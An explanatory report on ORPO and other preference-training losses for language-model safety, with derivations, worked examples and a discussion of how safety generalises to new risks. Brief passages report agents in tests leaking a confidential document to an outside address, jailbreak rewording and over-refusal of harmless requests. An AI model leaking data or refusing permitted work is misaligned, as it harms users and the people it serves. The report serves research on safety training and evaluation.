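# ORPO and supervised preference training for AI safety: how they work and how far they generalise to new risks

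## Safety training from preference pairs, and what makes a risk new

Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Hong, Lee and Thorne presented it in *ORPO* (March 2024) as a way to do in one training run what earlier methods did in two or three. Developers can use it to make a model more helpful or safer, depending on which answers the pairs mark as better. The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes using ORPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for safety on a public collection of safer and less safe answers. Researchers disagree about how far safety learned this way generalises beyond the training examples.

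### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this problem to the training objective, because predicting web text is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to close that gap.

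Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest kind of post-training. Someone (a paid writer, or a stronger model) supplies good answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model so that each token of each supplied answer becomes more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens, SFT minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model's probability, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Only the good answer appears in the sum. SFT copies that answer, and the formula has no place for what a bad one would have been.

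A preference pair consists of one prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the prompt "How can I find out what illness my neighbour has?", the chosen answer might decline to help with snooping and suggest asking the neighbour, while the rejected answer might explain how to persuade a clinic receptionist to reveal it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements like these are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

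Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from such comparisons by a roundabout route. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues, at the AI company OpenAI, used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, with 40 contractors producing the human data:

1. They ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts with written answers.
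2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers from best to worst, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings.
3. On 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all, the model wrote its own answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO) shifted the model towards answers with higher scores.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

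A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. It is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for contests between two competitors. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time, and an answer that scores two points higher is preferred about 88% of the time.

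Without a constraint, reinforcement learning shifts the model towards text that the reward model no longer scores accurately. The procedure therefore subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT.

### What DPO and ORPO left out

RLHF involves a lot of machinery. Developers have to train several models and sample fresh answers throughout, and a poor reward model can do great damage to the outcome, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues removed much of this with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They started from the fact that the best solution to the RLHF problem has a closed form. Turned around, that form expresses the reward through two probabilities, the trained model's and the reference model's:

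$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for straying. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore compute the loss directly from a fixed set of pairs, without training a reward model or sampling answers during training.

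ORPO drops the reference model too, and the separate SFT stage. Its loss is the sum of an imitation term, which is SFT on the chosen answer, and a contrast term, which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Method, in its usual form | Separate SFT stage | Reward model | New answers during training | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | yes | yes | yes | yes |
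| DPO (2023) | yes | no | no | yes |
| ORPO (2024) | no | no | no | no |

The older parts are still used. *RAPO* (2026), a method meant to produce safe reasoning that generalises, starts with a short SFT stage and then uses reinforcement learning.

DPO and ORPO normally train offline, on a fixed set of answers. In online training, the current model writes answers during training, and a reward model, a person or a program scores them. The feedback therefore applies to the model's own mistakes, whereas a fixed set can contain good answers that the model would rarely produce itself.

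Writers use these terms loosely. The PsyLite developers call ORPO a reinforcement-learning algorithm, although it does not sample and score new answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) centre their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, on a related distinction based on where the training answers come from. They call learning on-policy if the current model generates the answers and off-policy if the answers come from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. The standard DPO recipe has features of both, because the SFT model generates both answers in every pair, but the pairs stay fixed as training changes the model.

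Three public datasets supply most of the safety examples in the experiments of later sections:

- HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk to models and compare two answers at each turn; *Leftover Lunch* (2023) puts its size at 170,000 conversations.
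- BeaverTails, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, has 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm, built on provocative questions that average about 14 words.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, its sibling from the same university in Beijing, has 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference comparisons, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, sort into 19 categories of harm and three grades of severity.

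All three consist of text exchanges. The model in them says things; it does not send, buy or delete anything.

### Three ways for a risk to be new

Researchers call data out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in source, topic, form or combination of elements. A model may handle one of these differences well and another badly.

A new category of harm has no examples in the training data. For instance, PKU-SafeRLHF has categories for copyright and environmental damage, and BeaverTails has neither. A model that learned safety from BeaverTails alone would have been trained on few requests, if any, like one for help dumping solvent in a river.

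A known harm can also turn up in new wording or a new format. Most jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, work this way. The question about the neighbour's illness might be asked again as a scene for a screenplay, or in another language. *Owner-Harm* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents (models that act through software tools), reports a similar problem in filters rather than in trained models. A filter built from rules that name forbidden tools caught 100% of the harmful cases in the test its rules covered, but almost none in a test where the tools had unfamiliar names. A language model that judged the meaning of the request caught 62.7% on the first test and 59.3% on the second. Critics of ORPO suspect that it trains models to behave more like the rule-based filter.

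A risk can also be new because it combines familiar elements in a new way. The running example is an office assistant, built on a language model and equipped with an email tool, that is asked to send the staff medical-leave list to an outside supplier. Suppose its training included many harmless examples of writing emails, handling leave lists for the personnel department, and writing to suppliers about deliveries and invoices, but none that involved both the list and a supplier. The request is undisguised and belongs to a known category, since both BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF cover privacy violations. To decline, or at least to check first, the model has to connect what the file contains with who will receive it. A model trained only on the three datasets above would have to generalise even further, because those datasets include no examples with an email tool.

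Failures of this shape already occur in tests. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes agents that pass every permission check on every single tool and still read a confidential document, summarise it and send the summary to an outside address. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, give the idea a formal statement. Write $I$ for the instruction and $o_1,\dots,o_n$ for the screens that an agent sees while it works. Their tasks satisfy

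$$\mathrm{harm}(I)=\text{false},\quad \mathrm{harm}(o_i)=\text{false for every } i,\quad \mathrm{harm}(I,o_1,\dots,o_n)=\text{true}.$$

In one task the agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C, and a different page records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The leave-list request is easier than this, because a careful reader can spot the problem from the instruction alone. (If the file were called "list_v2" and only its contents showed what it was, the request would meet the stricter condition.)

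These cases each involve what this report calls a "risk configuration", a particular combination of request, context, format and available actions that makes an answer or act harmful. The term is not standard. A configuration is new if the training data never contained that combination, even if it often contained the parts. The closest established terms come from software engineering. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) uses "compositional safety failures" for harm that arises when components interact after each has passed its own checks, and it points to a long practice of testing for faults that only certain combinations of settings trigger.

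Experiments do not always separate the kinds of novelty. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF and used BeaverTails as one of their out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. Both datasets cover privacy, drugs and animal abuse, but only BeaverTails has a category for controversial politics. Moving from one to the other changes the source, the phrasing and some of the topics at once, so we cannot tell which change caused a drop in the score. Janiak and colleagues concede that clean OOD splits are hard to define for safety data because the datasets span many domains.

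### What safety scores count

The false acceptance rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers when it should decline. The attack success rate is the share of adversarially worded prompts that draw a harmful answer. For agents, the measure is the number of harmful acts, such as whether the agent sent a harmful email, regardless of what it wrote about doing so. Lower is better for all three.

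If a safety test counts only harmful replies, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. Bai and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in 2022, when they warned that too much focus on avoiding harm leads to "safe" replies that don't help the user. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, so testing for it requires harmless prompts with that resemblance. XSTest and OR-Bench are two collections of such prompts, both cited in *Suan* (2026), a paper on DPO for safety. A low refusal rate on everyday requests for recipes and summaries is weak evidence about over-refusal, since those prompts don't resemble harmful ones.

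Zhou and colleagues handle this by giving each harmful task a benign twin, the same workflow with one fact changed (the hot tub is at 32 °C). Their results show that the harm rate alone can mislead. At its high-effort setting, one proprietary model, GPT-6.1-sol, carried out the harm in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs on harmful tasks it looped until it ran out of steps. At low effort it did harm in 3.6% of runs but completed 83.6% of the benign twins, which makes it the better assistant despite the worse safety score. *ChainCaps* also reports both harm and benign task completion. Its runtime controls cut attack success from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, with 96–100% of benign tasks still completed. For the leave list, the natural twins are a request to send the supplier a delivery schedule and a request to send the list to the personnel manager who maintains it, since an assistant that blocks these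 along with the harmful email has not distinguished between them.

Critics hold that ORPO's imitation term teaches a model what safe answers look like but little about why they are safe. Janiak and colleagues found that ORPO's safety carried over worst among the alignment methods they compared, and they suggest its SFT component as a possible cause. But ORPO also learns from rejected answers through its contrast term, and the weakness may lie in the training data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some support to the data explanation, because training on the model's own outputs produced better safety scores than imitating supplied answers. An experiment to test these explanations would have to vary the loss, the source of the answers and the presence of written reasons one at a time, and comparisons often change several of them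 at once.

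## How ORPO's loss works

### What copying good answers does to bad ones

SFT on good answers can also make bad answers more probable, and Hong and colleagues took this side effect as their starting point. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, and tracked the probability it gave to both the chosen and the rejected answers during training. Both probabilities rose together, and at times the rejected answers were more probable than the chosen ones.

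A model's probabilities for all possible continuations of a prompt add up to 1, and a base model spreads much of that total over continuations that are not answers. SFT moves probability from these towards text that resembles the chosen answers, and rejected answers resemble them too. In the pair about the neighbour's illness, both answers address the user directly, in an assistant's tone, and talk about neighbours and illness. Training on the answer that declines makes these shared features more probable, including where they occur in the answer about the receptionist. The SFT loss has no term that lowers the probability of rejected answers.

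Hong and colleagues therefore added a penalty. Earlier researchers had stopped models from repeating themselves by penalising tokens that had just appeared. That method needs a list of tokens to penalise, and in a preference pair the rejected answer takes the place of the list. Hong and colleagues also thought that the penalty could be small, because they believed that SFT does most of the adapting and the penalty only has to steer the model away from what they call the "disfavored generation style".

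### From token probabilities to a loss

ORPO first reduces each answer to a single number. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, this is the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

$P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is then the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.6, $P$ is 0.6, however long the answer is.

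The next step turns $P$ into odds:

$$\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

A $P$ of 0.5 gives odds of 1, a $P$ of 0.6 gives 1.5 and a $P$ of 0.9 gives 9. The odds ratio, $\mathrm{OR}$, is the odds of the chosen answer $y_w$ divided by the odds of the rejected answer $y_l$. It is above 1 when the chosen answer has the higher per-token probability, $P$.

The contrast term passes the logarithm of that ratio through the logistic function $\sigma$:

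$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log\sigma(\log \mathrm{OR})=\log\left(1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{OR}}\right)$$

This loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for training a reward model, with the log-odds of an answer in place of its reward score. When the two answers are equally probable, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. It shrinks towards zero as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected answer, and grows without limit as they fall.

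In the full loss, a number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the contrast term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}$$

The imitation term averages over the answer's tokens instead of summing over them. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, point out that this term also keeps the trained model from drifting far from the data, as the reference model does in DPO. This is why ORPO doesn't need a reference model.

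### Why the loss averages over tokens

Without the averaging, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, the probability of the whole sequence is $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5\times10^{-23}$. The odds are this probability divided by 1 minus itself, and that divisor equals 1 to more than 20 decimal places. The answer's odds are therefore practically equal to its probability, and the odds ratio is practically a ratio of probabilities.

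Without averaging over tokens, length would also dominate the comparison. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, and the rejected answer has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The rejected answer as a whole is about 200 times more probable because it is half as long, even though each of its tokens is less probable.

Not every paper that describes ORPO includes this averaging step. *RainbowPO* (2024), which sets out many preference losses in a common notation, defines $P$ with the average, as Hong and colleagues do. Alfano and colleagues instead calculate the odds from the probability of a whole sequence of actions. Implementing their formula literally would therefore give a different method for long answers.

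The averaged $P$ is no longer strictly a probability, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. In a language with two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 at every step, the four possible two-token answers each have a true probability of 0.25, which adds up to 1. The averaged $P$ of each answer is 0.5, and these add up to 2. Hong and colleagues explain that odds of $k$ mean the model is $k$ times more likely to produce the answer than not, but that can't be literally true of the averaged quantity. For a 100-token answer with $P=0.6$, the odds are 1.5, but the chance of sampling that exact answer is about $6.5\times10^{-23}$. It is safer to read the odds as a score that rises with the typical probability of a token, and does so steeply as that probability approaches 1.

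### The gradient

Training moves the model's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, so the gradient tells us how hard a pair pushes each of its two answers up or down. Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the averaged probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The derivation needs two facts. The first is the gradient of the log-odds:

$$\nabla\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\nabla\log P+\frac{P}{1-P}\nabla\log P=\frac{\nabla\log P}{1-P}$$

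The other is that the derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-1/(1+e^{z})$, which becomes $-1/(1+\mathrm{OR})$ when $z$ is the log of the odds ratio. Together they give

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{OR}}\left[\frac{\nabla\log P_w}{1-P_w}-\frac{\nabla\log P_l}{1-P_l}\right]$$

The fraction in front is close to 1 when the model gives the rejected answer much higher odds than the chosen one, and close to 0 when the chosen answer has much higher odds. The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

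With the imitation term included, one training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$(1+\lambda a)\,\nabla\log P_w-\lambda b\,\nabla\log P_l,\qquad a=\frac{1}{(1+\mathrm{OR})(1-P_w)},\quad b=\frac{1}{(1+\mathrm{OR})(1-P_l)}$$

The 1 comes from the imitation term and does not depend on how the two answers compare, while $a$ and $b$ come from the contrast term and change as the model learns.

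In their March 2024 paper, Hong and colleagues leave out the minus sign in front of the gradient of the contrast term. Their derivation in the appendix also starts from $\log\sigma$, although the loss is $-\log\sigma$. Gradient descent with the printed formula would make the chosen answers less probable and the rejected ones more probable. The loss itself has the right sign, and training software normally computes gradients from the loss automatically, so this error is no reason to doubt the experiments.

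The other discrepancy is in the explanation of the factor $1/(1-P)$. Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when the probability of an answer is low, but the factor increases with probability, from 1.1 at $P=0.1$ to 10 at $P=0.9$. Their next sentence, which says that learning speeds up as the chosen answer becomes more likely, fits the formula better. *Exploring Applications of State Space Models and Advanced Training Techniques* (2024), a paper on recommendation systems, reproduces both the formula without its minus sign and the remark about low probabilities.

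Even the corrected remark needs a qualification, because the factor does not act alone. Writing out the odds ratio in $a$ gives

$$a=\frac{P_l}{P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)}$$

and the factor $1/(1-P_w)$ has cancelled. For a fixed $P_l$ below 0.5, $a$ falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable. It rises only if $P_l$ is above 0.5. So the contrast term speeds up the learning of an already probable chosen answer only while the rejected answer is itself very probable.

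### A worked example

Hong and colleagues used $\lambda=0.2$ for the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2. For an example with that value, suppose the chosen answer has $P_w=0.6$ and the rejected answer has $P_l=0.4$. Their odds are 1.5 and 0.667, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The imitation term is $-\log 0.6=0.511$. The contrast term is $\log(1+1/2.25)=0.368$, which falls to 0.074 when multiplied by $\lambda$. In the training step, the imitation term pushes the chosen answer's probability up with a weight of 1. The contrast term adds 0.154 to that weight and pushes the rejected answer's probability down with a weight of 0.103.

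The table gives the same quantities for a pair that the model still ranks in the wrong order and for a pair that it separates well.

| $P_w$ | $P_l$ | Odds ratio | Imitation loss | Contrast loss × λ | Imitation weight on chosen | Contrast weight on chosen | Contrast weight on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.916 | 0.236 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.346 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.511 | 0.074 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.103 |
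| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.223 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.015 |

Imitation dominates in every row, and by the last row the contrast term has almost gone. At 0.8 and 0.2 the push against the rejected answer is about one seventieth of the push towards the chosen one, so training has become nearly plain SFT. Whatever a model learns from rejected answers, it learns mostly from pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right. (Whether this matters for safety is a separate question, which depends on what the rejected answers could have taught.)

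Increasing $\lambda$ scales up both contrast columns in proportion and leaves the imitation weight unchanged. With $\lambda=1$, the contrast weights are 0.769 and 0.513 when the chosen and rejected answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the rejected answer now has a substantial effect. The contrast weights start higher than with a smaller $\lambda$, but they still shrink as the gap between the probabilities widens, falling to 0.294 and 0.074 at 0.8 and 0.2.

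ORPO leaves mostly in place the shared rise in log-probability seen in the OPT-350M experiment, and acts on whatever distinguishes the two answers. A general shift towards an assistant's tone, for example, might raise $\log P_w$ and $\log P_l$ by equal amounts. With $P_w=0.6$, $P_l=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the weights give a net push towards that change of $1+0.154-0.103=1.051$, slightly more than the 1 under SFT alone. Even for the pair that the model ranks wrongly, the net push is 0.885.

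Gorbatovski and colleagues found another way in which imitation enters the loss. The contrast term can be split exactly into three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)+\log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The first part repeats the imitation term, the second penalises giving the rejected answer a high probability, and the third offsets some of both. When the chosen answer has probability 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, the parts are 0.511, 0.511 and −0.654, which add up to the 0.368 found above. "Imitation" and "contrast" are convenient names for the two terms as Hong and colleagues wrote them, but the contrast term also rewards copying the chosen answer.

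Work by Alfano and colleagues suggests that the fading contrast is a weakness. They used an evolutionary search to find better preference losses, testing them on simulated robots whose true reward they knew. The best losses kept widening the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected behaviour well after the chosen one had become more probable. They then designed a loss for language models that starts with imitation and shifts its weight to the contrast during training, and they report that it beat existing methods. ORPO has no such schedule, and its balance shifts toward imitation as its pairs separate. However, they ran the search on robot control, where the pairs and rewards are much cleaner than in arguments about what an assistant should refuse.

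### How large λ should be

Hong and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral (both 7 billion). They also compared values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 by training Mistral on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that covers general tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics.

With a weight of 0.1 on the contrast loss, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers stayed close together. The rejected answers did not become less probable, and the model reduced the contrast loss by making the chosen answers more probable. With a weight of 0.5, the chosen answers' probability rose and the rejected answers' fell. With a weight of 1.0, both fell, but the rejected answers' fell faster.

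Hong and colleagues designed the penalty because SFT failed to keep the probability of rejected answers low, but at $\lambda=0.1$, the setting they used for their best models, the penalty did not lower it either. Their clearest evidence that the penalty can lower it comes from a run with $\lambda=1.0$, on the same small model and data as the pilot experiment. In that run, the rejected answers became less probable, while the chosen ones stayed about as probable as under plain SFT.

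The drop in the chosen answers' probability at $\lambda=1.0$ on Mistral is harder to explain, because the loss always pushes that probability up. The most likely reason is that all answers share the same parameters, so a step that makes one rejected answer less probable also makes similar text less probable, including the chosen answers in other pairs.

On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations in several subjects, the model trained with $\lambda=1.0$ did worse than the one trained with $\lambda=0.1$ at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at the humanities, science questions and role-play. Hong and colleagues suspect that a strong contrast makes a model adapt too closely to the chosen answers in the training set. They do not claim that a smaller $\lambda$ is always better, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best one-stage results with $\lambda=1.0$,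 the largest value they tried. Developers training for safety therefore have no default $\lambda$ to rely on, and two models trained with ORPO may have learned very different amounts from their rejected answers.

### Odds or probabilities

A contrast term could use the plain probability ratio $P_w/P_l$ instead of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this would lower the probability of rejected answers too much when the term is combined with SFT, because the model has not yet adapted to the kind of text it should produce.

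The loss depends on the ratio between the two answers, and an odds ratio reaches a given value with a smaller gap in probability than a probability ratio does. With the chosen answer at 0.8, an odds ratio of 16 requires the rejected answer to fall to 0.2, while a probability ratio of 16 requires it to fall to 0.05. The odds version therefore stops pushing the rejected answer down sooner. With $\lambda=0.2$, the weight of that push falls from 0.103 when the chosen and rejected answers are at 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.015 when they are at 0.8 and 0.2. In the probability version, it falls from 0.080 to 0.040.

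Hong and colleagues illustrated this by drawing 50,000 pairs of probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and plotting the log odds ratio and log probability ratio of each pair. The log odds ratios spread much more widely (their standard deviation works out at about 2.6, against 1.4 for the log probability ratios), so ordinary differences between answers already produce a large odds ratio. Real pairs differ from these random draws because the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt tend to be probable or improbable together. When both probabilities are small, the two ratios are nearly equal. For example, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, the probability ratio is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 2.58.

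A training run on UltraFeedback is better evidence. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the rejected answers quickly fell below −4, which means a typical token had a probability under 2%. With the odds ratio and the same settings, it fell that low only after the model had begun to overfit. Hong and colleagues warn that suppressing rejected answers this strongly can make a model's text degenerate.

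### What ORPO saves

DPO has to keep its reference model in memory alongside the model being trained. Both models process both answers in each pair, which takes four forward passes (runs of text through a model to obtain its probabilities). ORPO needs only two, so Hong and colleagues correctly describe it as halving the forward passes. Each training step also includes a backward pass to compute the gradient, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. DPO runs the backward pass only on the model being trained, as ORPO does, so by that rule of thumb ORPO saves about a quarter of the computation per batch. The memory saving is also less than half, because the reference model is frozen and needs no space for gradients or the values the optimiser stores.

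DPO users can reduce the difference. Because the preference pairs are fixed, they can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model before training starts.

A single training stage is not always shorter than two. In their experiments with the smaller models, Hong and colleagues trained ORPO for 10 passes over the data and kept the best checkpoint. For DPO, they ran one pass of SFT and then three of preference training, and the best checkpoint usually came from the first or second preference pass.

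### The original results

Hong and colleagues tested how well their models followed instructions and how highly a reward model scored the models' answers. They measured instruction following mainly with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline is an early OpenAI model in the older version and GPT-4 in the newer one.

Phi-2 trained with ORPO won 71.8% of comparisons on the older version and 6.4% on the newer, compared with 50.6% and 0.8% for Phi-2 trained with SFT and then DPO. Llama-2 with ORPO reached 81.3% and 9.4%, ahead of Meta's chat version of the same model, trained with RLHF (71.3% and 5.0%). The better of two Mistral models reached 91.4% and 12.2%, slightly above Zephyr-β, a well-known Mistral model trained with SFT and DPO (90.6% and 11.0%). These scores were good for 7-billion-parameter models in early 2024 but are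 now dated.

The DPO baselines may be unreliable. Hong and colleagues report that their Llama-2 models trained with SFT, and with SFT followed by DPO, produced output they could not evaluate. They read this as a sign of ORPO's strength. But other teams had trained working models of this size with the same two steps, so poor tuning explains the failure at least as well.

The second set of tests used two datasets and OPT models of three sizes. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same dataset each time, compared ORPO's answers with those of each alternative. The figures are ORPO's win rates in per cent.

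| Dataset | Model size | Against SFT | Against PPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 125M | 84.0 | 66.1 | 41.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 350M | 82.7 | 79.4 | 49.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 78.0 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2 | 71.4 | 48.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5 | 85.8 | 50.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4 | 65.7 | 57.8 |

ORPO beat plain SFT in every comparison, so the contrast term helps. It lost to or tied with DPO at the two smaller model sizes and beat it at the largest. Its wins over PPO are weaker evidence, because PPO was trained with a different, smaller reward model than the one used to judge the results. Hong and colleagues name this mismatch as a likely cause of PPO's low scores.

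These results don't measure safety on unfamiliar risks, because the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, HH-RLHF. That dataset includes comparisons about harmful requests, so a high reward score on it partly reflects safer answers, but the win rate combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one number. Hong and colleagues reported no false acceptance rate, attack success rate or test of over-refusal.

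In a smaller experiment, Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar they were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Phi-2's answers to the same prompt were more alike after ORPO than after DPO (an average similarity of 0.89, against 0.80), but its answers to different prompts were less alike (0.52, against 0.60). The researchers infer that ORPO concentrates probability on the tokens it trains the model to produce. This is to be expected, because ORPO's loss relies heavily on imitation.

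Later work has challenged the one-stage design. Gorbatovski and colleagues asked whether ORPO needs an explicit imitation term, since the contrast term already contains a copy of it. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback, tuned each method separately, and scored the results on the newer AlpacaEval with a correction for answer length. ORPO as published, starting from the base model, won 14.8% of comparisons. A separate SFT stage followed by the contrast term alone won 24.1%, about level with DPO at 23.4%. The full ORPO loss on top of the same SFT model won only 13.4%, so the gain came from training on the contrast term alone after SFT, rather than from the extra SFT stage itself. These scores again measure instruction following and don't directly measure refusals. But they mean that a weak result for one-stage ORPO, on safety or anything else, isn't enough on its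 own to blame the odds ratio.

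## How other offline preference losses differ from ORPO

Four other losses are common in work on safety training from fixed sets of answers. DPO is the oldest and most used. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a set margin (*SimPO*, 2024). *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced CPO for machine translation. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only single answers marked good or bad, not pairs.

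In the formulas, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a whole answer (the product of its token probabilities), and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The quantity $r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ measures how far training has raised the answer's probability above the reference model's.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w)-r_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

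$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}1-\sigma(r_\theta(y)-z_0) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ 1-\sigma(z_0-r_\theta(y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

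In SimPO, $\gamma$ is the margin. In KTO, $z_0$ is a threshold that good answers should exceed and bad answers should fall below. *InPars+* (2025) describes CPO's contrast term as DPO's with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model. A uniform distribution gives both answers the same probability, so the two reference terms cancel.

| Loss | Imitation term | Reference model | Paired data | Length averaging in the contrast |
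|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DPO | no | yes | yes | no |
| SimPO | no | no | yes | yes |
| CPO | yes | no | yes | no |
| KTO | no | yes | no | no |

SimPO's loss is more similar to ORPO's than it looks. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, it is ORPO's contrast term with a probability ratio instead of an odds ratio, and with no imitation term added. Hong and colleagues tried that version of the contrast term and rejected it.

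### When the chosen answer is a refusal

Refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long, so these choices matter more for safety pairs than for most others. In the pair about the neighbour's illness, for example, the refusal might have 20 tokens and the harmful answer about the receptionist 200. Some DPO training might raise the refusal's log-probability from −40 to −35 and lower the harmful answer's from −20 to −30.

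The refusal's log-probability has risen by 5 and the harmful answer's has fallen by 10, so with $\beta=0.1$ DPO's loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.201. But the model is still about 150 times more likely to write the harmful answer than the refusal. Most of the improvement came from the harmful answer, whose 200 tokens had to lose an average of only 0.05 each in log-probability.

SimPO and ORPO would both still rank this pair as wrong, since the refusal averages −1.75 per token and the harmful answer −0.15. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) makes the general point that SimPO's ranking of two answers agrees with how likely the model is to generate them, while DPO's often doesn't. (The agreement is with likelihood per token, so it isn't exact when lengths differ.)

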